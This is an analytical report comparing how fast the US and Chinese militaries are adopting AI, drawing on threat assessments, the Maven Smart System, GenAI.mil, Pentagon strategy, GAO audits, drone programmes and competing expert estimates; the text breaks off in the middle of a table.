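### The Annual Threat Assessment

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) released its Annual Threat Assessment on March 18, 2026, using information up to March 14. It calls China the "most capable competitor" to the United States in AI and says that China aims to take the lead by 2030. It also says that China is driving AI adoption "at scale" at home and abroad, thanks to its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. These statements are about AI in general and do not assess the armed forces separately.

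In the AI chapter, the agencies write that AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, but they don't name the countries that used it. The PLA has not fought in any of these conflicts, so the remark can't be about Chinese forces in combat. In the pages on China, the agencies write that China is "probably" making "steady but uneven" progress on the capabilities the PLA would use to seize Taiwan, but they don't mention what part AI plays in those capabilities.

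Little of this was new. Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* shows that the agencies had already used the 2030 goal and the phrase "steady but uneven" in March 2025. The new assessment mostly changed the emphasis. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major subtheme of the assessment, which treats AI as a strategic matter and not just a technical one.

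Summaries of the assessment can make it sound more specific than it is. The Cipher Brief describes the intelligence agencies' view of China's AI strategy and writes in the next sentence that Beijing is deploying autonomous drones "at speed" and building swarms into its doctrine. A reader could easily attribute the drone claim to the agencies, but it appears in neither the AI chapter nor the China pages. The agencies may know more about such drones than they published, since they offer policymakers further information in classified briefings.

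### The commission's report

The third official source is a congressional body with a different job. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, and to recommend laws and other action. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has three chapters on subjects close to military AI:

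- "Active Intercept" deals with China's efforts to narrow the American advantage under the sea. The PLA's tenders for software to recognize submarines by sound belong to the same contest.
- "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize" is about how China turns data into "assets and ammunition". PLA writers have complained for years that they lack good military data.
- "Silicon to Sovereignty" concerns China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from the silicon wafer to the finished model.

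The commission's chapter titles are worded as warnings, as one might expect from a body that proposes legislation. The undersea title also implies that the United States is still ahead there. The words "efforts" and "bid" in the titles describe what China is trying to do, not which systems its units have. Unlike the intelligence agencies, the commission holds public hearings and publishes research it funds, so outsiders can check some of its evidence.

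### The reported lag in drones

The New York Times reported a much stronger assessment of Chinese progress on April 12, 2026: the United States had fallen behind China and Russia in AI-enabled drones. *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*, an account of the article by the Turkish outlet Harici, attributes this assessment to three sources in US defence and intelligence agencies.

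The newspaper's wording, as quoted in Torre News' *US losing AI drone race to Russia and China* (2026), is narrower than those headlines. Pentagon officials had concluded that "America's program for unmanned combat drones was lagging China's". StrategyPage's *AI Equipped Weapons Proliferating* (2026) adds that these drones could fly independently alongside combat aircraft, and that Russia's lead was in developing factories for advanced drones. The concession therefore covers one class of aircraft and comes from unnamed officials, not a published Pentagon finding.

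The officials reached this conclusion after studying the September 2025 parade in Beijing, which displayed the aircraft but not their software. They may also have had secret information. Harici writes that the Pentagon "finalized" its assessment by analysing the parade, which suggests that the assessment began earlier. Without secret information, the concession is decent evidence about China's aircraft but weak evidence about its AI.

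It also seems to conflict with the Pentagon's December report, which described the AI in Chinese drones as mostly modest or still to come. Both could be right, because the report's comments cover AI features that companies advertised in 2024, while the officials were comparing whole drone programmes a year later. China could be ahead in building the aircraft even if their software is still fairly simple.

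Saying "we are behind" helps make the case for more money and faster production, so it may be less credible than an admission that only hurts the speaker. Harici reports that the authorities urged defence companies to speed up. A month later, according to The Cipher Brief, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington could have "wholesome discussions" about AI with China "because we are in the lead". Bessent meant AI in general, so the two statements don't contradict each other, but each suited its speaker's purpose.

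### How much weight to give official reports

China's government rejects such reports as propaganda. After the March 2025 threat assessment, Liu Pengyu, the spokesman for China's embassy in Washington, said the United States had long "hyped up" the China threat as an excuse to maintain its military hegemony, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*.

Liu has a point about motive, because a frightening report helps the Pentagon ask Congress for money. But if the Pentagon only wanted to exaggerate, it probably wouldn't have called Chinese AI features "modest". Liu's remark doesn't address any particular claim about AI.

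American politics can also make these assessments milder. In the preface to its 2025 report, the Pentagon writes that relations with China are "stronger than they have been in many years". The report came out soon after Trump had accepted an invitation to visit Beijing (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). The 2026 defence strategy then demoted China from the "pacing challenge" to a second priority behind homeland defence and the Western Hemisphere, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the 2026 threat assessment understates cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan.

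The evidence of political influence is better for what officials write about their own performance. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, found that a September 2026 report to Congress listed the Pentagon's accomplishments but obscured its depleted weapons stocks. This is a reason not to be reassured when a report omits something, though it doesn't prove that officials slant their judgments of Chinese AI.

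The Pentagon's past forecasts are one test of its judgment. In 2020 it expected China's stock of nuclear warheads, then in the low 200s, to double within a decade. It estimated that China had in the low 600s by the end of 2024, so the stock had roughly tripled in less than half that time. In this case the Pentagon had underestimated China, the opposite of what one would expect from Liu's complaint. But this is only one forecast, and warheads are easier to track than software. The Pentagon has made no comparable numerical forecast for military AI.

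Some of the unclassified figures also seem inconsistent. The 2025 report puts China's fleet of surveillance satellites at more than 359 in January 2024 and counts 67 launches that year, which add up to 426, but it then gives a total of more than 500. The two totals may use different definitions, though the Pentagon doesn't explain the difference. The mismatch probably comes from merging contributions by several offices, and readers can infer little from it about the secret evidence, but it is a good reason not to rely on any single precise number.

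An official judgment that matches public research confirms it only if the two are independent, and often they may not be. The Pentagon openly draws on company papers, air show displays, social media and a commercial cybersecurity firm, so its analysts may also have read the same tenders and journals as the researchers at CSET and RAND. The most valuable official statements are those that could not easily have come from public sources.

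The Pentagon states flatly that AI products have been delivered to the PLA, and the data company TRS lists PLA universities among its customers. It is therefore reasonable to believe that some products have got past the contract stage. The Pentagon's claim is not evidence that ordinary units have these products or that the products work well.

The next edition of the Pentagon's report should be more informative, because it will probably cover 2025, when PLA units began asking for DeepSeek. If it names a language model in use at a PLA headquarters, it would be the first official US statement to do so. If it again mentions only an "opportunity", either the Pentagon's analysts have not seen widespread use or they don't want China to know that they have.

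## How far the US military has adopted AI

The United States has taken some military AI through every stage of adoption, from research in 2017 to combat in 2026, and much of that history is public. The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, software that helps American forces find targets and decide how to strike them.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, stepped in soon afterwards and is still the main contractor.

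Maven's models detect and identify objects in images and video from sources such as drones and satellites, and direct analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that work, combines these detections with other data to help users decide what to do next. For example, the software might mark a missile launcher in drone video and attach its coordinates. An intercepted radio signal from the same spot would make the identification more likely to be correct. An analyst would check the result, and staff officers would then decide whether to strike and with which weapon. The "tactical cloud" in PLA tenders was meant to do much the same job.

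In 2023 Maven moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images. It became a program of record there, meaning a permanent programme with its own funding, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon was still turning the Smart System itself into a program of record in April 2026, according to CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

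In May 2024, Palantir won a five-year production contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. The first order was for $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million a year later because it expected a surge in demand from military users.

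The new ceiling allowed the Pentagon to order up to $1.275 billion under the contract. By June 2026 it had ordered about $293 million, or 23% of that, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. The technology site 3DTested puts the total investment in Maven at $13 billion, but that figure probably includes a separate Army agreement to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir software of all kinds, so it is a poor measure of spending on Maven.

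The number of Maven users is more informative. NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said it had quadrupled in a year to about 20,000, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*. 3DTested measures the same increase from March 2024, so the count probably dates from early 2025 and may now be much too low.

The clearest evidence of fielding comes from the U.S. Army, which is using Maven to automate tasks that staff used to do on an older command-post system. In February 2026 it held a week of lessons for people who would train others in their units. The Army's head of Maven training said the Army was fielding it "so fast" that instruction had to catch up. Senior instructors were still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, so some units probably had the software before the Army had decided how to teach it.

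Claims about Maven's performance are harder to check. According to 3DTested, Whitworth said in March 2026 that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The site also reports that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war. Not all of that improvement is due to Maven, because sensors, computers and data links have also improved greatly since 2003. The comparison also covers only the number of targets produced, not whether they were the right ones.

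### The 2026 war with Iran

American forces used Maven in the war with Iran. 3DTested, citing SpaceNews, writes that Maven reportedly enabled them to process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

It is unclear what "process" means here. Maven may have found some of the targets in new images. But air bases and missile factories don't move, so planners probably had many of them on a list before the war, and the software may only have helped rank them and match them to weapons. If Maven can recommend 1,000 targets an hour, the software didn't limit the number of strikes. The figure also doesn't show how many recommendations officers rejected, or how many were wrong.

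The war is still good evidence of routine use. Maven already had thousands of users, unlike some new systems that go to war as experiments with their developers on hand to run them. 3DTested reports that American forces had used Maven in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul and to supply Ukraine with target coordinates in 2022. Demand had grown fastest among the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, so the evidence that these headquarters use Maven routinely is much stronger than the evidence that every battalion does.

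The evidence for autonomous weapons in the war is weaker. The defence acquisition newsletter *Headlines* reported that American forces used attack drone boats in combat for the first time when three Corsair boats, made by Saronic, hit the naval port of Bandar Abbas. The attack shows that the boats are past the trial stage but, like Chinese footage of drones, it does not show how much their software decided.

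### GenAI.mil

Unlike Maven, which is a specialist tool, GenAI.mil is for everyone in the Pentagon, a workforce of about 3 million soldiers and civilians. The website opened in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini. The Air Force's Personnel Center says in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that this version of Gemini can handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

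Much of the use is for ordinary office work. Staff can ask questions, upload documents and have the models search them, or run longer research tasks. A contracting officer at Fort Hood used GenAI.mil to speed up contract support, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Employees have also built their own AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task.

The number of users grew quickly:

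| Date | Users |
| --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 80,000 |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million |
| May 2026 | 1.3 million |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million |
| End of August 2026 | 1.7 million |

The last figure, from Fortune (2026), is about 57% of the workforce. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, blamed the slow start on confusion about where to find the tool, what it was for and what the rules allowed. If Michael is right, the main obstacle was administrative, and the Pentagon removed it within weeks.

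Average use was light, however. CDO Magazine (2026) reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May, which is about 44 each since December, or roughly two a week. Recent joiners lower that average, but a few enthusiasts probably wrote a large share of the prompts, so the typical user may have written even fewer. The user count may also include people who tried the site once and never came back.

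The Pentagon also announced models before staff could use them. In January, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* named xAI's Grok as one of the models on GenAI.mil. In February, the Pentagon announced that it would add OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and in June The Next Web wrote that both had been added. But DefenseScoop reported that staff could not use either model until August 31, more than six months after the ChatGPT announcement.

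### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The strategy from the Department of War (2026) created seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one leader. The projects had six months, until July 9, to hold a first demonstration with the product's users.

| Project | Purpose | Known progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
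| GenAI.mil | Language models for all staff | Already in use when the strategy came out |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support | Unveiled on June 25 |
| Swarm Forge | Contests to find and test new ways of fighting with AI | 25 companies chosen for a test, results unclear |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work | Staff are building agents on GenAI.mil, but the project's own progress is unclear |
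| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation | Unclear |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Unclear |
| Project Grant | A more active approach to deterrence | Unclear |

Agent Network is the most relevant to combat. Its agents constantly scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). The Pentagon unveiled it two weeks before the deadline, which suggests the project was on schedule. The unveiling doesn't show that real users had demonstrated the system, let alone that the military had fielded it.

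The strategy also gave the services and commands 30 days to choose at least three more AI projects each and appoint someone to lead AI integration. Hiring plans were due within 60 days, and tests of the models' "objectivity" within 90. Most progress reports go to senior officials, not the public, so outsiders can't tell how many of these deadlines the Pentagon met.

One deadline, which can be partly checked, requires the Pentagon to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon added Gemini 3.0 Flash to GenAI.mil in late April, according to *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026). Google had released the model to the public about four months earlier, in December. The long wait for ChatGPT makes it even less likely that the Pentagon was meeting this deadline.

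The data deadlines are also evidence of an older delay in making data available to developers. Hegseth counts "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of war among America's main advantages, and PLA writers complain that the PLA has very little of it. But the strategy also gave the services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data, which a May 2021 Pentagon memo had already required them to keep. That Hegseth repeated the order almost five years later suggests developers still could not easily find and use the data.

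### The dispute with Anthropic

Under the strategy, the Pentagon should use only models without company rules that "may limit lawful military applications", and officials had 180 days to write "any lawful use" into new contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Salcedo noted that the Pentagon was already moving to replace Anthropic in April. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October.

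The change took time because staff had to move work to new models and presumably test it again. But the Pentagon had other strong suppliers, so it lost much less than it would have with only one. Something similar happened in 2018, when Palantir replaced Google on Maven. Google has since returned as the first supplier of models to GenAI.mil. The PLA is less exposed to this kind of dispute with suppliers when it uses open-weight models such as DeepSeek's.

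### What the auditors found

The American record is fuller than the Chinese one in large part because of budgets, court cases, press reports and audits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published its latest review of military AI on October 14, 2026.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 AI uses reported across the Pentagon as of February 2026, though officials thought the real number was probably higher. In 2022 GAO had counted at least 685 AI projects, mostly in research and development, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). Only 23 of the Army's 232 projects and about 39 of the Navy's 215 had led to procurement. The two counts measure different things and are both incomplete, so the lower number in 2026 doesn't mean that the Pentagon has cut back on AI.

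For the new review, GAO asked officials from ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each, including target recognition and AI agents. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some of the projects were at an early stage. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

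The sample is small, and GAO warned that it can't show how common the problems are. The survey also dates from the summer of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so the answers came before Hegseth's strategy. The survey is better evidence about safety checks than about delay.

Safety checks can slow adoption or speed it up. According to Hegseth's strategy, the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI was based on nearly the opposite view, that checks would make people trust AI and so adopt it faster. By February 2026 the office responsible for the plan had filled only three of its ten positions, and 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished in April.

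Both arguments have some merit. Dropping a review can get a product to its users sooner. But if nobody monitors a target-recognition model after delivery, its users may discover that it fails in snow only when they need it. They may then stop trusting it, which could well delay routine use.

### Slow acquisition

Large weapons take far longer to deliver than office software. GAO's 2026 weapons assessment found that major programmes expect to take more than 12 years to deliver a first working capability. The average rose again that year despite frequent promises to speed up, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026). In GAO's view, the Pentagon often measures success by money spent rather than capability delivered. Using Maven's contract ceiling to measure adoption is a similar mistake.

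The 12-year figure covers ships, aircraft, missiles and other large programmes, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the military adopts AI software. GenAI.mil, for example, reached a million users in about two months. But AI built into a new aircraft can't enter service before the aircraft does. Comparing the 12 years with the short deadlines in many Chinese tenders would be just as misleading.

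The Pentagon announced another set of reforms, the Acquisition Transformation Strategy, in November 2025. Congress added its own reforms in the defence authorization act for 2026 to cut paperwork and favour commercial products. There is good reason to doubt that these reforms will work quickly, because GAO found in both 2024 and 2025 that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same purpose and that development remained slow.

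The authorization act could also slow some projects. The Army is developing a network called NGC2 to connect its commanders and their data. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Congress withheld half of the project's continued funding until the Pentagon explained how it would spend the money and showed that the system was secure. That may delay NGC2, but deploying a command network that an enemy can break into could be worse.

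Pentagon officials told GAO that more oversight would hurt their technology projects. GAO found that people trying to follow the spending and progress of such projects often had to rely on "who you know". American openness therefore has limits, even for insiders. A separate GAO review, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), recommended that federal agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

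### Drones

Replicator is the clearest case of the US military missing a goal it had set. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, mainly to counter China's advantage in numbers. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the programme faced "immense technological and personnel challenges" from the start. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds of drones, not thousands. Outsiders can call this a failure because the Pentagon had announced a number and a date, which China has not done for its intelligentized forces.

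The next attempt, the Drone Dominance Program, is much larger. It offers industry $1 billion over two years for more than 300,000 small attack drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. That is about $3,300 per drone. Companies compete in four rounds called "gauntlets", and the Pentagon buys from the winners.

After the second round, in September 2026, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). That figure counts planned purchases rather than deliveries, and it is a fifth of the overall target of 300,000. Drones this cheap may contain very little AI. A soldier can fly one into a target using the video from its camera, so even meeting the full target wouldn't necessarily be a large step in AI adoption.

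Swarms depend much more on software, and the United States is still testing them. In early 2026 it carried out what officials called the first "kinetic" drone swarm on American soil, meaning that the drones made actual strikes. But when the Pentagon invited companies to join Swarm Forge a little later, it admitted to shortfalls in its current arsenal, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. In June it chose 25 companies, including Anduril and Lockheed Martin, for the project's next test (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). The shortfalls it admitted are consistent with the reported view of some American officials that their combat drones lag behind China's.

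Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to develop drones and robots for all the services. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that it should open in late 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo set the first deadlines for organizing the command two months after Hegseth proposed it. Even if the Pentagon meets all those deadlines, the command is unlikely to put many more drones into ordinary units before 2028.

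## Why estimates of relative pace disagree

Informed people disagree about which military is adopting AI faster. Some of the disagreement is real, but much of it comes from measuring different things, such as the number of data centres, the quality of drone swarms or the speed of recent improvement.

### The rival judgments

The largest American lead reported in recent coverage comes partly from a misreading. In April 2026 Military Times reported that the American armed forces had a "commanding" AI lead over China, attributing this view to West Point's Modern War Institute. In the original article, from March, Captain Kyle Dotterrer used the word only for American computing infrastructure and investment. Dotterrer counted more than 4,000 American data centres and about 400 Chinese ones, but called such advantages "less decisive than they initially appear". China can generate more than twice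 as much electricity as the United States, and Washington had recently let Nvidia sell H200 chips there. Dotterrer's main argument is closer to a warning than to a claim of a large lead, because it holds that AI ideas cross borders within weeks or months and that the advantage therefore goes to the military that fields them fastest.

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul had taken a similar view in Foreign Affairs two weeks earlier. They credit the United States with "critical advantages" in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, but expect China's rapid experiments to keep the gap narrow. They think the outcome depends on which side can develop and scale up new capabilities faster.

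Scharre (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, is more pessimistic in *Losing the War of the Future*, writing that American technological dominance is "waning" and that the two countries are at "essentially technological parity" in AI. Scharre holds this view partly because Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, and partly because the United States struggles to build cheap drones. Ukraine makes four million a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. Scharre thinks the United States had an edge until recently in using AI for intelligence and planning, but expects China's military to have equally capable models within months.

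That forecast is about access to models. A military also needs connected sensors, clean data and trained staff before it has anything like the Maven Smart System. Scharre accepts this and argues that adoption matters more than invention. Britain pioneered aircraft carriers but fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation.

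Some observers think China leads in drone swarms. Chen Yi-fan, of Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Military Times that the PLA "has taken the lead" over the American military, and mentioned the drone carriers the PLA already has in service. A carrier can launch many drones, but having one does not show how well the drones coordinate. The public swarm demonstrations in both countries have been trials, so any Chinese lead may be a lead in testing.

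Chinese scholars are more cautious than Chen. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University said that China's academic literature "is frank that China cannot currently close the overall gap". Yi blames a lack of operational data and the PLA's centralized command culture, which is poorly suited to the quick local decisions that AI makes possible. Qi doesn't rank the two countries but writes, without giving examples, that both have already put AI into many weapons and support systems. Qi adds that neither is willing to appear weak.

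| Who | Judgment | What it mainly measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dotterrer | Commanding American lead in infrastructure, but less decisive than it looks | Civilian resources |
| Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul | American advantages, narrow gap | Resources and experience now, speed later |
| Scharre | Near parity in AI, American dominance waning | Lag between models, and the trend |
| Chen | Chinese lead in swarms | One kind of system |
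| Yi | China can't yet close the overall gap | Level across all military AI |
| Qi | No ranking | Both sides' motives |

Most of these judgments are compatible. China could be ahead in swarms and behind in everything else, and its models could be four months behind while its command software is four years behind. Brookings' *Who holds the advantage* records disagreement about the wider military balance, but broad agreement that it has to be judged one domain at a time.

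Who would win a war is a separate question from who is adopting AI faster. In *The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars*, Heath (2026) calls China's ability to outfight the American military "seriously overstated". Heath could be right even if the PLA is adopting AI very quickly, because a force can have good software and still fight badly.

### Level, rate and lag

"Ahead" can refer to how much AI a military has adopted (its level), how fast that amount is growing (its rate), or how many years it trails the other side (its lag). In an invented example, country A leads in level with 100 working AI systems to country B's 40, but B leads in rate because it adds 30 a year to A's 20.

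| | Now | In 2 years | In 4 years | In 6 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's systems | 100 | 140 | 180 | 220 |
| B's systems | 40 | 100 | 160 | 220 |
| B's lag | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year | None |

In a hypothetical example, country A has 100 military AI systems and adds 20 a year, while country B has 40 and adds 30 a year. B is three years behind, because A had 40 systems three years ago if it was already adding 20 a year. If both rates hold, B catches up in six years. Someone could therefore correctly say that A is far ahead or that B is adopting AI faster.

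Percentages can make B look even faster. B grew by 75% this year and A by 20%. If an analyst assumed that both rates would continue, they would expect B to catch up in about two and a half years instead of six. Small programmes often have high percentage growth because they start from so little, so percentages tend to make the side that is behind look faster than it is.

The lag between models is also different from the lag between fielded systems:

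lag in fielding = lag in models + China's adoption time − American adoption time

Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one four months after the American model's release. If the Pentagon takes 24 months to field a tool built on the American model and the PLA takes 18 months to field one built on the Chinese model, China will have its tool two months before the United States. If the PLA takes 30 months, China will be ten months behind.

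The Cipher Brief calls an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" from a military standpoint, since armed forces take years to absorb AI. This goes slightly too far, because if both militaries took equally long, the one with the better model would still field it first. But their adoption times could easily differ by more than a few months, and then the military that adopted faster would be first.

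The disagreement is therefore about how long each military takes to adopt AI, and nobody has published those times for comparable systems. Dotterrer thinks China built its institutions to move civilian technology into the military quickly, but Yi's point about centralized command suggests that the PLA may then be slow to use it well. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) argues that the United States is losing its ability to field advanced technology at scale and at speed more than it is losing its technological edge.

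Scharre and Dotterrer also disagree about whether Washington can extend the US lead in AI models. Scharre wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and thinks extending a three-month lead to 18 months would give the United States useful time. Dotterrer describes chip controls as porous and politically short-lived. Even if Scharre is right, the extra 15 months would help only if the Pentagon used them to field AI systems.

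### What secrecy does to a count

Public contract counts depend on how many contracts a military signs and on how many it publishes:

visible contracts = all contracts × share published

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a military's AI contracts rise from 1,000 to 2,000 while the share it publishes falls from 50% to 20%. Published contracts would drop from 500 to 400, so outsiders would see a 20% decline even though the total had doubled. Conversely, if the total stays at 1,000 and the published share rises from 20% to 50%, published contracts would rise from 200 to 500 without any real growth.

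The best evidence of Chinese growth is the 20% rise in public AI awards between 2023 and 2024 in the data of McFaul and colleagues, but the true growth depends on what share of its awards the PLA published each year. If it published 50% in 2023 and 60% in 2024, the total number of awards did not grow, whereas if the share fell from 50% to 30%, the total doubled.

Counts of public contracts always understate China's level of military AI adoption because they miss secret contracts. How secrecy affects the apparent growth rate depends on whether the share of contracts made public is rising or falling, which outsiders don't know. The PLA's tenders from 2023 and 2024 have gone offline, and in 2025 China tightened its rules on posting military information. Both suggest that the share may be falling, in which case newer counts would understate growth.

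The 2020 records give some idea of how much is hidden. Fedasiuk and colleagues list 21,086 contract awards by the PLA and state-owned defence firms from April to November of that year. Of these, 2,513 (12%) were classified, 2,127 as confidential and 386 as secret. (The study's text gives a slightly lower number of public awards than its table, which would put the classified total at 2,732.) The classified awards cover goods of every kind, and nobody outside China knows how many involved AI. If AI's share was 1.9%, the same as among public awards, there were about 48 classified AI contracts. At 20%, there would be about 500, more than the 343 public ones.

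Even the figure of 2,513 classified awards may be too low. The same records include about 83 award notices for every 100 public requests, but only 37 for every 100 classified ones. Secret projects may take longer or fail more often, but it seems at least as likely that buyers publish outlines of many classified requests and never announce the winner. If classified requests had produced award notices at the public rate, there would have been about 5,600 classified award notices.

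American secrecy complicates the comparison too. CSET counted 300 American and 119 Chinese AI contracts in the same eight months of 2020. If both countries published the same share of their contracts, the United States signed about two and a half times as many. But if China's published share was less than about 40% as large as the American share, China signed more. If, as a rough but not unreasonable guess, the Pentagon published 60% of its AI contracts and the PLA 20%, the true totals were 500 American and 595 Chinese contracts.

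Secret projects are probably larger than public ones on average, so a count may miss a larger share of the spending than of the contracts. Leaving out secret projects makes both countries' spending look too low, and nobody knows which country's is underestimated more.

### Requests compared with working systems

Comparing Chinese requests with American deliveries makes China look more advanced than it is. Even careful researchers can confuse one stage with another. In Foreign Affairs, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul write that their analysis of procurement requests shows the PLA "is delivering", but their example is that it is "developing" drone swarms. The longer CSET study by Probasco and colleagues separates the stages more carefully.

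News reports often make even stronger claims. Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure*, a Ukrainian summary of the same article, says that China is experimenting at a pace the American acquisition system "cannot match". The claim compares how fast China starts small experiments with how fast the Pentagon buys things in general, but the Pentagon also runs quick experiments and some Chinese programmes are slow.

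Estimates that count only systems outsiders can see in use make China look further behind than it is, while those that treat Chinese procurement requests as working systems overstate its progress. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because nobody knows how many of the requests led to working systems.

Comparisons of how quickly the two militaries adopt language models can rely on dates for different kinds of events. The first known PLA document naming DeepSeek appeared within weeks of the R1 model's release, whereas the Pentagon took about four months to put Gemini 3.0 Flash on GenAI.mil. The PLA seems much faster by these dates, but the first is for a document and the second is for a tool that staff could use.

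### What the proxies measure

Because so little is public about military systems, analysts often use national figures as a substitute.

| Proxy | Whom it favours | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 4,000 American data centres, about 400 Chinese | United States | Counts buildings of any size, most of them civilian |
| Chinese generating capacity more than double the American | China | Most of the electricity has nothing to do with AI |
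| Chinese models three to seven months behind | United States, slightly | The PLA can often download the models, but may not use them well |
| China produces nearly twice as many science and engineering PhDs | China | Few of them work on military AI |
| 28% AI adoption in the United States, 24th in the world | Other countries | Civilian use, and the ranking alone doesn't show China's position |

The number of data centres is an especially crude measure. A country with 400 centres of 100 megawatts each would have twice the capacity of one with 4,000 centres of 5 megawatts each. The United States does have much more AI computing power than China, but the ratio of ten to one comes from counting buildings. That ratio is also a poor guide to the computing power available to a ship or forward base that has lost its link to the cloud. Dotterrer points out that a model running well in Virginia is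 useless to a unit whose own hardware can't run it.

Computing power may become a better proxy as militaries use AI more heavily. Scharre compares it to factory capacity in the industrial age, because a military that runs thousands of AI agents all day needs many chips. For now, the PLA can run a capable model at a headquarters on a few dozen chips, so comparing national totals of computing power probably exaggerates the American military lead.

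Policies, like procurement requests, can mislead because they don't show whether anything was delivered. Dotterrer treats the decision to allow H200 sales to China as a significant erosion of the American advantage in computing. But Scharre reports that no H200s had reached China under the new policy by April 2026, and The Cipher Brief wrote in June that Beijing was steering its companies away from buying them.

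Counting civilian adoption could raise estimates of China's relative pace. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) contrasts an American bet on the most advanced models with a Chinese bet on using cheaper, "good enough" models across the economy. Some of that experience may reach the PLA through military-civil fusion, but military adoption faces obstacles that factories don't, such as security clearances and enemy jamming. The Star's *The AI race* (2026) quotes Bresnick on a related Chinese strength, the ability to make large amounts of military equipment very quickly. This is an advantage in drones, though many cheap drones contain little AI.

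Scharre proposes measuring the Pentagon's AI adoption by the computing power on its classified and unclassified networks, the number of people who use AI each month, and the number of tokens they process. He also wants evidence that the tools make work faster or more accurate. These measures would be much better than counting data centres, but the PLA is unlikely to publish matching figures, so they would improve knowledge of the American side only.

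### Definitions and translation

Comparisons of spending depend heavily on what counts as AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues judged that the PLA spends between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI, "likely on par" with the Pentagon. They cite Pentagon spending in 2020 of $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems.

| American spending counted | Chinese spending as a multiple of American |
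| --- | --- |
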